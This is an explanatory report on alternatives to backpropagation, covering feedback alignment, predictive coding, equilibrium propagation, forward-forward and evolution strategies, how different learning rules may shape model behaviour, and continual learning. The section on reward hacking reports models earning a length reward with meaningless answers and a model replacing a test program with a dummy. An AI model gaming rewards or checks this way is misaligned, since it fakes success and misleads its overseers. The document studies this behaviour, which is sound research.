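AlphaZero learned without human games, but it used backpropagation, as did the networks in every experiment described so far. Backpropagation solves the credit-assignment problem, which is to work out which weights should change, and by how much, when a network makes a mistake. The effect of a weight in the last layer is easy to calculate because it acts directly on the output, but a weight in an early layer affects the output only through all the layers above it.

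### What backpropagation requires

The smallest network with this problem has two weights. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get a hidden activity h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output. If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, then h is 0.5 and the output is 1. Suppose the right answer, y, is 3. The error e is the output minus the right answer, or −2. If the loss is half the squared error, the chain rule gives

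slope for w₂ = e × h = −2 × 0.5 = −1

slope for w₁ = e × w₂ × x = −2 × 2 × 1 = −4

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises w₁ to 0.9 and w₂ to 2.1. The output rises from 1 to 1.89, closer to 3.

Real layers have many units, so h becomes a list of numbers and each weight becomes a matrix:

h = f(W₁x), output = W₂h

δ = f′(W₁x) ∘ (W₂ᵀe)

W₂ ← W₂ − η e hᵀ

W₁ ← W₁ − η δ xᵀ

Here f is a simple function each hidden unit applies, such as setting negative numbers to zero; f′ is its slope; and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. W₂ᵀ is W₂ with its rows and columns swapped, which sends the error back along the same connections. The result, δ, is each hidden unit's share of the error. In a deeper network, the computer repeats the second line for every layer, from the top down.

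This calculation has several requirements. It reuses x and h on the way back, so the computer has to store every layer's activity until the error arrives. Its backward weights must exactly match the forward ones. That is easy for a computer but implausible for a brain, which has no known way to keep a return connection at the same strength. Every part of the network must also have a usable slope, which rules out rounding, all-or-nothing pulses and calls to an outside program. An early layer can't change until the error has passed through all the later ones. Al Mubasher and Awad compare ten families of alternatives and find that none avoids all of these requirements while matching backpropagation in scale and range of tasks.

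### Sending the error back through other weights

Feedback alignment changes one term. It replaces W₂ᵀ with B, a matrix of random numbers that stays fixed throughout training:

δ = f′(W₁x) ∘ (Be)

In the two-weight network, setting B to 1 gives w₁ a slope of −2, which has the right sign but half the true size. Setting B to −1 would at first move w₁ the wrong way. Learning can still succeed because the forward weights adapt to B. The error signals sent through the random B change W₁, so the hidden activity comes to reflect B. The update to W₂ depends on that activity, so W₂ gradually comes to resemble Bᵀ, and the error signals become more accurate.

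Direct feedback alignment gives every layer its own random matrix, connected straight to the output, so that all layers can update at once. Another refinement, the Kolen–Pollack method, also trains B. The change to W₂ is −η e hᵀ, and both e and h are also available where B connects, so B can receive the same change with its rows and columns swapped. If both matrices also shrink by 1% at every step, less than 1% of their initial difference remains after 500 steps, so B ends up matching W₂ without W₂ being copied.

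### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding began as a theory of how the brain processes what we see. It treats each layer's activity as a prediction of the next layer's, and it adds up the prediction errors in a quantity called the energy:

F = ½‖h − f(W₁x)‖² + ½‖y − W₂h‖²

During training, the program holds the output at the right answer and lets the hidden activity drift downhill, h ← h − γ ∂F/∂h, until it settles. Only then do the weights change, and each uses just the activity at one end of its connection and the remaining error at the other:

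W₁ ← W₁ + η [f′(W₁x) ∘ (h − f(W₁x))] xᵀ

W₂ ← W₂ + η (y − W₂h) hᵀ

In the two-weight network, h starts at 0.5, the value computed from the input. The output would be correct if h were 1.5, so h settles between the two, at 1.3. This leaves an error of 0.8 at the hidden unit and 0.4 at the output. The method therefore increases w₁ by 0.8 and w₂ by 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, each times the step size. Backpropagation also increased both weights, but in a different ratio, by 4 and 1 times the step size.

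Equilibrium propagation compares two settled states. The network first settles with its output free to move. Then a weak pull of strength β draws the output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. If E is the energy without the pull,

slope for w ≈ (1/β) × [∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state]

Scellier and Bengio, who introduced the method, proved that this estimate approaches the true slope as β shrinks to zero. Since a real nudge can't be infinitely small, researchers often pull the output towards the answer, then push it away by the same amount, and divide the difference by 2β. The true slope for w₁ is −4. With predictive coding's energy and β = 0.01, the one-sided formula gives −3.81 and the two-sided formula gives −4.01.

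Neither method needs a separate backward pass, and a suitable physical circuit could settle by itself. But in their usual forms, both send signals up and down through the same weights while they settle, so they don't fully remove the need for matching connections.

### Training each layer on its own

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who made backpropagation popular, proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which sends no error between layers at all. Each layer learns to tell real examples from false ones. To recognise handwritten digits, for instance, a real example could be a picture of a 7 marked with the label "7", and a false one could be the same picture marked "4". The layer's "goodness", G, is the sum of its squared activities. Training raises it above a threshold θ for real examples and lowers it below θ for false ones:

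L = −log σ(G(real) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(false))

W ← W − η ∂L/∂W, for that layer's own loss and weights only

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If θ is 2 and a layer has two units with activities 1 and 2, its goodness is 1² + 2² = 5, and it gives the example a σ(5 − 2), or 95%, chance of being real. The slope of L is simple to compute because the calculation stays within the layer, and the computer can discard the layer's activity as soon as it has updated the weights. To classify a new picture, the program can try every label and choose the one with the highest total goodness.

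### Scoring random changes

Evolution strategies need no slopes, even within a layer. The program adds random noise to all the weights, scores the altered network, and repeats this for many different alterations. It then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

estimated slope = (1/(Nσ)) × (sum over N trials of score × noise direction)

In this formula σ is the size of the noise. Suppose we want to maximise f(x) = −(x − 3)², starting from x = 0, and we try noise of +0.1 and −0.1. The scores are −8.41 and −9.61, so the estimate is

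[−8.41 − (−9.61)] / (2 × 0.1) = 6

The true slope, −2(x − 3), is also 6. The match is exact because f is a parabola, whose curvature affects both trials equally. For most functions a small error remains.

Each trial changes every weight but returns only one score, so the estimate of any single weight's slope is noisy. If a million weights matter equally, the random error in one pair's estimate is about a thousand times the slope. Averaging a million pairs would bring the error down to the size of the slope. However, the score can come from anything the computer can run, including networks that use rounding and programs that call other programs.

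### How close the alternatives come

The survey by Al Mubasher and Awad, from August 2026, lists the largest published result for each family. Most are on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports a larger result than any in the survey. The figures for evolution strategies come from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025).

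| Method | Test | Result | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment with fixed random weights | ImageNet | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy | |
| Weight Mirror, which learns the backward weights | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% correct | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.5% to 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Predictive coding trained by equilibrium propagation | ImageNet, right answer among five guesses | 86.8% | 87.8% |
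| Forward-forward | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2%, with ResNet-50 |
| Evolution strategies | Predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 3.40 | 3.58, with a different architecture |

The methods that do best on ImageNet are those that most resemble backpropagation. Fixed random backward weights work well on small images but fail badly on ImageNet, and letting those weights learn recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. Product feedback alignment, which builds its backward weights from a product of matrices, scores 0.4 to 1.2 points below backpropagation. But it still sends an error signal down through the layers, so it removes little beyond the need for the backward weights to match the forward ones.

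These networks are also small by present standards. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, and the largest K2-Horizon model has over 30,000 times as many. The survey finds no result for product feedback alignment even on ResNet-50, let alone on a large language model. A gap of half a point at this size could stay small or grow, as forward-forward's does.

### Getting an error signal through many settling layers

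Until recently, predictive coding worked well only in shallow networks. When the program fixes the output at the right answer, the error is at first only in the output layer, and it moves down one layer per settling step. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment* (Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) shows that the signal also shrinks by roughly a factor of γ per layer when it first arrives. With a typical γ of 0.05, a layer five layers below the output initially receives about three ten-millionths (0.05⁵) of the signal.

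*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem as an imbalance of energy. Layers near the output held several orders of magnitude more energy than the early ones, and accuracy fell once a network had more than five to seven layers. Networks trained by backpropagation had no such imbalance. One of the paper's remedies divides the error by γ when it first reaches each layer, which cancels the shrinkage. Together with a change to the weight update, this made 15-layer networks competitive with backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

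Casnici and colleagues instead added learnable connections from the output directly to every layer. A single settling step was then enough, and training took over 60% less time than with ordinary predictive coding. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, rescaled the network so that it stayed stable at over 100 layers, though only on simple classification tasks.

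Kerjan and colleagues applied both settling methods to full-size ImageNet for the first time, using a 10-layer convolutional network. The network's error rate was 13.2%, compared with 12.2% under backpropagation. They conclude that when equilibrium propagation scales badly in other physical systems, the cause may be those systems and not the method. The one-point gap makes this conclusion reasonable, although results from a single 10-layer network can't show whether the gap grows with network size.

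Other evidence suggests that harder tasks may widen the accuracy gap between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation. Vinayak and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, trained a network with 13 sets of weights on two collections of tiny photographs. Equilibrium propagation scored 93.9% on the collection with 10 categories, compared with 93.8% for backpropagation, but 71.1% on the one with 100 categories, compared with 75.1%. The network's loss hardly changed during training unless it had skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers.

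Settling is also slow on ordinary chips. Vinayak and Srinivasan ran 120 steps for the free state and 50 for each of the two nudged states, whereas backpropagation needs one pass forward and one back. Training took over 30 hours on a powerful graphics processor, partly because their software used the processor inefficiently. Equilibrium propagation also used more memory, at 1,612 megabytes compared with 1,324 for backpropagation on the equivalent ordinary network.

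### Why forward-forward falls behind with depth

Among the methods that train layer by layer, forward-forward differs most from backpropagation and has the largest gap. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) trace this gap to two mechanisms.

One is that the layers are chasing moving targets. Each layer learns from the output of the layer below, which is changing at the same time, so an improvement in one layer can spoil what the next has just learned. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average excess loss V after k steps obeys

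V_k ≤ (1 − ημ/2)^k × V₀ + floor

where μ measures how steep the loss is away from its minimum. The first term fades quickly, but the floor doesn't, and it depends on how strongly changes in one layer are amplified in the next. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that learning must get stuck. In small test networks, though, progress did slow sharply after about 1,000 steps, at a level that depended on depth.

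The other mechanism is collapse, in which different inputs produce increasingly similar activity in deeper layers. Wu and colleagues measured how similar a layer's activity is for each pair of inputs, with 1 meaning that the activities point in the same direction. In their analysis, these similarities approach 1 exponentially with depth. If the remaining difference shrank by 10% per layer, for example, two inputs with a similarity of 0.5 would reach 0.94 after 20 layers. Images of a cat and a truck would then produce nearly the same activity, and every example would push the weights in much the same direction. Backpropagation counteracts this because the correct answers for the cat and the truck differ, so their errors differ at the output, and the chain rule carries that difference back to the layer where their activities became similar.

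The collapse theorem assumes that each layer's weights are independent draws from one distribution, which describes an untrained network better than a trained one. The experiments are more convincing. Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let slopes flow within each block but not between blocks. On photographs in 10 categories, accuracy was 53% with 12 blocks of one layer, 76% with two blocks of six, and 79% with a single block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%, 33 points more than the one-layer blocks. Cutting the flow between layers accounts for about 26 of those points. The other 7 must have a different cause, and the goodness objective is the most likely one.

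The gap is clearer in language modeling. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes and measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. As the models grew from 7 million to 124 million weights, perplexity fell from 138 to 28 with backpropagation but only from 516 to 258 with forward-forward. Forward-forward did not improve with the last increase in size, which more than doubled the network. Another local method did much better by having every layer predict the next token itself, and its perplexity fell from 166 to 42. But its perplexity still grew relative to backpropagation's, from 1.2 times as high in the smallest model to 1.5 times in the largest.

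Some earlier tests had been more encouraging. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) compares an improved version of forward-forward with a closely matched backpropagation network that differs only in letting gradients pass between layers. On artificial data labelled by a small random network, forward-forward went from 0.2 points behind with 5 categories to 2 points ahead with 50. On real photographs, backpropagation's lead instead grew from 2.4 points with 10 categories to 5.9 with 100.

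Chen's explanation is that adding categories to the artificial task mostly adds outputs, whereas adding categories of photographs also forces the network to make finer distinctions. On larger photographs in 100 categories, forward-forward reached only 49.4%. Chen also tested the claim that forward-forward saves memory because it doesn't need to store activities. On an 8-gigabyte graphics card, backpropagation with each batch split into smaller parts needed 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157 images a second, while forward-forward needed 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138 images a second.

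### Pretraining a language model by evolution

Evolution strategies had long been impractical for large networks because every trial needs its own altered copy of the weights. Sarkar and colleagues reduced this cost with a method called EGGROLL. Where a layer has a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, they build the noise from two thin matrices, A and B:

E = (1/√r) × A Bᵀ

With r = 1, A and B are single columns. A layer with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 random numbers per trial instead of 16.8 million. The saving in computation comes from splitting the layer's response to an input u:

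u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + σ(uB)Aᵀ

Computing uMᵀ takes the most work, but it uses the same weights in every trial, so a graphics processor can compute it for thousands of trials together. The second part takes little computation. The program recreates the noise from stored random seeds, so separate processors have to exchange only their scores. Each alteration is very simple, but the sum of many can change the matrix in any direction. With large populations, EGGROLL trained models with billions of weights about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies did. Sarkar and colleagues prove that in very large networks EGGROLL's updates approach the true slope.

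To show what the method allows, Sarkar and colleagues built a language model that backpropagation could not easily train. It is a recurrent network with 6 layers, 256 numbers per layer, and weights that are all 8-bit integers (int8). It has no separate function f, and it departs from plain multiplication and addition only by cutting off results too large for 8 bits at the limit. They trained it from random weights to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 up to 1,048,576 variants per update. An influential 2017 study had used at most 1,440.

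With the largest population of variants, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent, needed 3.58. With only two variants, the model did much worse on the same data.

This doesn't show that evolution strategies learn better than backpropagation. The two models differed in architecture as well as learning rule. Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline, since developers normally train transformers with refinements such as Adam, which even Karpathy's name generator uses. And although both models saw the same amount of text per update, the evolved one used about 180 times as much processor time. With that much computation, the transformer could have been far larger or trained on far more text.

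Both results are also poor in absolute terms. At 3.40 bits, the model typically gives the right character a probability of about 1 in 11, roughly what the name generator achieved on much simpler data. Still, the run shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model from random weights, even one whose parts have no usable slopes. We can't tell from this run how much more computation a model a million times larger would need.

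Evolution strategies are much closer to practical use in the later stages of training. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to improve a recurrent language model with 14 billion weights that had already been pretrained by backpropagation. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, the model's score rose from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 competition. In a smaller experiment, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 35% of problems in an arithmetic game when trained with EGGROLL, compared with 23% when trained with a standard reward-based method that uses backpropagation, given the same hardware and time. EGGROLL didn't have to store anything for a backward pass, so it could run 1,024 attempts in parallel on the processor, compared with 64 for the other method.

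Reward training mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already built, so developers could replace backpropagation in reward training well before they could in pretraining. Most of the resulting model's knowledge would still come from backpropagation during pretraining.

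## Do networks trained by other learning rules turn out different?

Developers could replace backpropagation while keeping the same architecture, data and objective. Whether the new model would behave like the old one depends largely on what the new learning rule optimises. Evolution strategies, equilibrium propagation, predictive coding and feedback alignment are all designed to lower the same overall loss as backpropagation, with varying accuracy. Forward-forward and some rules modelled on the brain instead set a separate goal for each layer or connection.

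Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024) review nine brain-inspired rules in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*. The oldest, Hebbian learning, strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together:

w ← w + η × (activity at the input end) × (activity at the output end)

This formula has no error term. In a common version that also lets weights decay, the weights drift towards whatever input pattern appears most often, whether or not it helps with the task. We expect such a network to differ from one trained by backpropagation. We have much more reason to expect similar networks when a rule approximates the gradient, which is the list of slopes for all the weights.

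### Different routes down the same slope

A learning rule can lower the loss without computing the gradient exactly, because any small enough step within 90 degrees of backpropagation's direction lowers it. In the two-weight network that outputs 1 when the right answer is 3, predictive coding's first step is about 19 degrees away from backpropagation's. Feedback alignment's first step is about 13 degrees away if the backward weight is 1, but about 139 degrees away if it is −1, so in that case the loss would rise at first.

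Learning rules that reduce the same loss from the same starting weights should produce similar networks, but not necessarily identical ones. The two-weight network gives the right answer whenever its weights multiply to 3. With very small steps, backpropagation ends with weights of about 1.29 and 2.33, while feedback alignment with a backward weight of 1 ends with about 1.17 and 2.56. These two networks give the same output for every input. But large networks that give the same outputs on their training examples can still differ on other inputs, so their similarity has to be tested.

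### When evolution strategies follow the gradient

Evolution strategies have the best mathematical case for being equivalent to backpropagation. On average, their update is the gradient of a smoothed score, which averages the scores of all the models in the neighbourhood of the current weights. Sarkar and colleagues prove that this approaches the gradient of the model's own score in large networks if the noise shrinks fast enough. With noise of size σ in a model with d weights, the random change has a length of about σ√d, so adding weights pushes the altered models further away unless σ falls. The theorem says that

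if σ√d → 0, the error shrinks in proportion to (σ√d)^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how smoothly the gradient changes.

The theorem requires the score to vary smoothly close to the current weights, though it can jump further away. Neither the score nor its gradient may grow faster than some fixed power of the size of the weights. The overall size of the weights, and of the gradient at the current weights, must also stay bounded as the network grows.

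Sarkar and colleagues use cubic functions to show that when the noise is too large, the error can be as large as σ²d, up to a constant factor. For a million weights, σ²d is 0.01 when σ is 0.0001, 1 when σ is 0.001, and 100 when σ is 0.01. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the network grows, the error may not disappear, and the update keeps some information about how the curvature changes. If σ shrinks more slowly, the error can grow without limit.

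The theorem also holds for EGGROLL's less computationally demanding noise, even in its simplest form, but under stricter conditions. The curvature has to change slowly near the current weights, and the noise can't produce extreme values too often. In both versions, the result concerns an average over infinitely many trials in ever larger networks. It doesn't establish whether a particular σ is small enough for a particular model, or how close 30 trials come to that average.

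### What very wide networks learn

*The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) describes what several learning rules do in networks with infinitely many units per layer, which are easier to analyse because the random differences between units average out. The results depend on a number, γ₀, that controls how much the hidden features change during training.

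When γ₀ is close to zero, the hidden features stay as they were at the start. Backpropagation can still use small weight changes in every layer, but feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and a Hebbian rule all become equivalent to training only the last layer, because the backward weights never come to match the forward ones.

When γ₀ is larger, feedback alignment's error signals come to resemble the true gradient, and its hidden features change to suit the task. In a simple two-layer network, a number H measures how strongly the hidden features line up with the right answers. It starts at 1, and for a right answer y it ends at

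H = √(1 + γ₀²y²) under backpropagation

H = 1 + a² under feedback alignment, where a³/2 + (1 + ρ)a = γ₀y

Here ρ is the initial correlation between the backward and forward weights. If γ₀y is 10, H reaches about 10 under backpropagation and 7.1 under feedback alignment with unrelated backward weights. It reaches only 6.0 if the backward weights start out identical to the forward ones. The error signals are more accurate in that case, but the features don't have to change as much.

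The Hebbian rule in the study weights each example by its current error, so it uses some information about the task. But its hidden features mostly follow the statistics of the input, and nearly all useful learning happens in the last layer. The theory therefore supports the distinction between rules that approximate the gradient and rules with local objectives, and it also shows that feedback alignment approximates the gradient only if the features can change during training. The experiments testing the theory used small artificial tasks, so they don't show how large the differences would be in a language model.

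### Comparisons with the human brain

We can also compare learning rules by how closely the networks they train match the human brain in their responses to pictures. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, Leutenegger (2026) trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 photographs with each of four rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a rule based on the timing of pulses. The study compared the networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects. For each pair of pictures, it measured how much the network's responses differed and how much a brain area's responses differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. The main results concern V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see.

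The original version, from May 2026, seemed to favour local rules. After one pass through the training photographs, similarity to V1 had fallen by 90% under backpropagation but only 25% under predictive coding. In August, Leutenegger published a correction. The network's normalisation layers, which rescale its activity, should use fixed statistics from training during testing. For predictive coding and the pulse-timing rule, a software fault made these layers recalculate their statistics from each batch of test pictures, which hid the drift the study was trying to measure. Repairing the fault removed predictive coding's apparent advantage. The correlation with V1 fell by 0.040 over the whole of training under predictive coding and by 0.031 under backpropagation.

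The August correction kept the claim that training makes networks less like V1 under every rule, but two other analyses weaken it too. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the untrained network's lead over backpropagation disappeared when the test pictures were 32 pixels wide, like the training photographs. In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) fitted weighted sums of each network's activity to the scans. With this method, the network trained by backpropagation predicted V1 better than the untrained one, both in the original scans and in all eight people from a second dataset. These analyses mainly compare backpropagation with no training, so they leave the claim unsettled for the other rules.

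Differences between the trained networks are also hard to interpret. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) found no significant differences between the four rules in LOC, a brain area that responds to objects. Feedback alignment gave the lowest similarity to V1, but it had also learned least, classifying 39% of new photographs correctly, compared with 75% for backpropagation and about 57% for the other two. The study is a particularly poor test of predictive coding, because training changed the weights in the first layer by only about 2% and didn't update the third layer at all.

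Even a perfect measurement of similarity to the brain would be an indirect way to compare two networks. If their correlations with the brain are r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other can be anywhere within

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

In the repaired comparisons of all four rules, the networks' correlations with V1 are around 0.05 or lower. The brightness of each picture alone scores 0.054, about the same as the best network. These scores also reveal little about how similar the networks are to each other, because two networks that both score 0.05 could be nearly identical or almost perfectly opposed, and even two that score 0.7 could be uncorrelated. Researchers would learn more by comparing the networks directly, as they did with Pythia and Mamba.

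### Reward hacking in a small test

Language models provide more direct evidence about behaviour. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of several pretrained models with evolution strategies, using only 30 altered copies per update. They compared this mainly with GRPO, a standard form of reward training. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely.

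One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, solved 10.0% of these problems before fine-tuning. Evolution strategies raised this to 60.5%, while the best reward-training method reached 32.5%.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, with the reward

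R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

If the question is "Name one primary color" and the reference answer is "Red", any three-character answer earns full marks, even a meaningless one. The team ran each setting four times and measured how far the model's probabilities had moved from those of the original. GRPO could include a penalty, β, for moving away, but evolution strategies had no such penalty.

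| Method | Average reward (higher is better) | Distance from the original model | Meaningless answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

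The averages exclude runs that produced meaningless answers. Models trained with evolution strategies achieved similar rewards without cheating and, in most comparisons, stayed much closer to the original model.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this happens because evolution strategies optimize the average score of a group of models with similar weights. If a way of cheating works only for one precise set of weights, the other models score badly and lower the average. GRPO also makes random choices at every token, which gives it more chances to find a symbol that earns the reward. The team had no direct evidence for this explanation.

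If the explanation is right, it limits how far we can rely on Sarkar and colleagues' theorem. Smoothing discourages a narrow cheat only when the noise is large enough to reach beyond it, but the theorem applies when the noise is too small for smoothing to matter. Qiu and colleagues also scored only each altered model's most likely answer. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves that answer unchanged, so the true gradient of the score is zero almost everywhere. Their runs made progress only because the noise was large enough to change some answers.

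Smoothing might also do little against cheats that still work after small changes to the weights. Replacing a test program with a dummy, as GPT-OSS-120b learned to do, could be one such cheat. The conciseness experiment used one model and one simple loophole, so it is an interesting lead but weak evidence that evolution strategies reduce reward hacking in general.

### Forgetting and variety

Later studies didn't reproduce the large advantage of evolution strategies on Countdown. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies with a different version of GRPO. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, GRPO solved 56.4% of problems and evolution strategies solved 53.0%. Qiu and colleagues had reported 14.8% for GRPO and 37.3% for evolution strategies on the same model, so a weak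 GRPO baseline probably explains much of the original gap.

Abdi and colleagues also found that training with evolution strategies can weaken a model's older abilities. While the model learned Countdown, they kept testing it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under evolution strategies, its HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Evolution strategies moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did and changed nearly all of them, whereas GRPO hardly changed about 95% of them. This evidence comes from one model and one test of older abilities.

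Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) repeated the comparison in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and explained why the weights move so far. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. After training on the first task, Countdown, the model scored 75.1% on it with evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. But over the four tasks, its general knowledge score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. In a smaller Llama model, evolution strategies raised Countdown accuracy to 37.4%, but it fell to 20.3% after three more tasks. With GRPO, it rose slightly over the same three tasks, from 37.8% to 40.3%.

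With only 30 trials, nearly all of each update is random. Under a simple approximation, Hoy and colleagues' formula implies that at most about 8 billionths of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The model still learns because the useful parts of successive updates add up, while most of the random movement is in directions that hardly affect the task. After T updates with step size s and N trials each, this random movement should have carried the weights a distance of

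√(s²Td/N)

With s = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula predicts that the weights move by 87, and the team measured 87.3. After all four tasks, it predicts 173, and they measured 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.8. The two methods also moved the weights in almost unrelated directions, but models on the straight line between their final weights performed about as well as the two endpoints.

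Directions that don't matter for Countdown can still matter for other abilities, so a long enough random walk damages those abilities. Hoy and colleagues found much less forgetting with 100 updates per task than with 300. By their formula, using 3,000 trials instead of 30 would also cut the distance walked to a tenth, but each update would take a hundred times as much computation. So the forgetting may come mostly from small populations and long runs, and evolution strategies with very large populations might avoid most of it.

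Another difference has better support. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) gave models several attempts at each mathematics problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. Allowing more attempts can change which model scores higher. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores 40% with one attempt but over 99% with ten.

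Across models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, evolution strategies usually matched or overtook reward training by the second attempt, and their lead grew with more attempts. With enough attempts, some reward-trained models did worse than the models they started from. Hayes and several colleagues had worked on the original Countdown study, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that evolution strategies cover a wider range of solutions than GRPO.

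### Which inferences a new rule would threaten

A change of learning rule alone most threatens findings about behavioural tendencies. Models trained with evolution strategies and with GRPO can reach the same accuracy yet differ in what they forget, how varied their answers are and perhaps whether they cheat. Researchers found these differences only by running other tests, because training scores didn't show them. We should therefore be cautious about assuming that a rate of flattery or deception measured in one model holds for a model trained by another rule, even if that rule approximates the gradient.

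Capability trends are more likely to hold for rules that approximate the gradient closely, as long as developers can run them at the same scale. Even then, a finding about how performance grows with extra attempts might still change. For rules with local goals, both capability trends and findings about internal structure may not hold. The theory of wide networks suggests that such rules can leave the hidden features poorly suited to the task, and forward-forward's results in language modelling show how much performance can be lost with this kind of training.

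Most research methods would carry over, because researchers can question a model or decompose its activity without knowing how it learned. The main exceptions are tools that use gradients to trace which internal activity caused an answer. These would need adapting for a network like EGGROLL's integer model, whose parts have no usable gradients.

The language models in these fine-tuning studies had all been pretrained by backpropagation, so most of their knowledge and habits came from it. To compare the rules themselves, researchers would have to pretrain large models from random weights with different rules, keeping the architecture, data and objective the same, until the models predicted text equally well. They would then give the models the same further training and the same tests for flattery, deception and reward hacking. They would need several runs per rule, because two models trained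 by backpropagation can also differ from each other. For now, no alternative rule can pretrain a large enough model at a reasonable cost.

Researchers could run a smaller version today by training copies of one pretrained model, some with evolution strategies and others with GRPO, in the coding environments that Yudelson and Ivanov filled with loopholes. They could then compare copies that earn equal rewards. This would test whether evolution strategies still discourage cheating when the cheats are more useful than a few meaningless symbols.

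## What would change if systems kept learning after release?

Whichever learning rule developers use, they normally stop applying it when they release a model, so the weights stay fixed after that. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at one time. Software can save notes from one task and put them into the context for a later one. The developer can also use records of past conversations to train the next version.

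*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes learning from experience in a way that covers all of these:

(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience)

U is whatever procedure does the updating. While a present model is working, U changes only the notes. If a successor's U also changed the weights, then after a year's work the system would be a different network from the one its developer tested.

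Deployed models still rarely keep learning after release. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described them as largely static, with knowledge that ends at a fixed date. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

One reason may be that stored experience already provides much of the benefit. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement came from earlier tasks. With no memory, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and also updating its weights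 with GRPO raised it to 51.6%. But the longest series had only 44 tasks, and a context window can't hold everything a worker learns in a year.

### Learning at several speeds

Engineers who let weights change during use face catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites older knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues try to reduce it by making parts of the network learn at different speeds. A transformer has only the two extremes, since attention responds afresh to every token while the feed-forward layers never change after training. Their design, Hope, replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks. Each block has its own interval, C, and follows the rule

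every C tokens: weights ← weights − η × (sum of the slopes over the last C tokens)

Each block updates its weights once every C tokens and keeps them fixed in between. Over 8,192 tokens, a block with C = 512 updates 16 times and one with C = 2,048 updates 4 times. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but also forget faster. If an update erases something from a fast block, a slower one may still hold it. Training also links the blocks' starting weights, so the lost knowledge can return.

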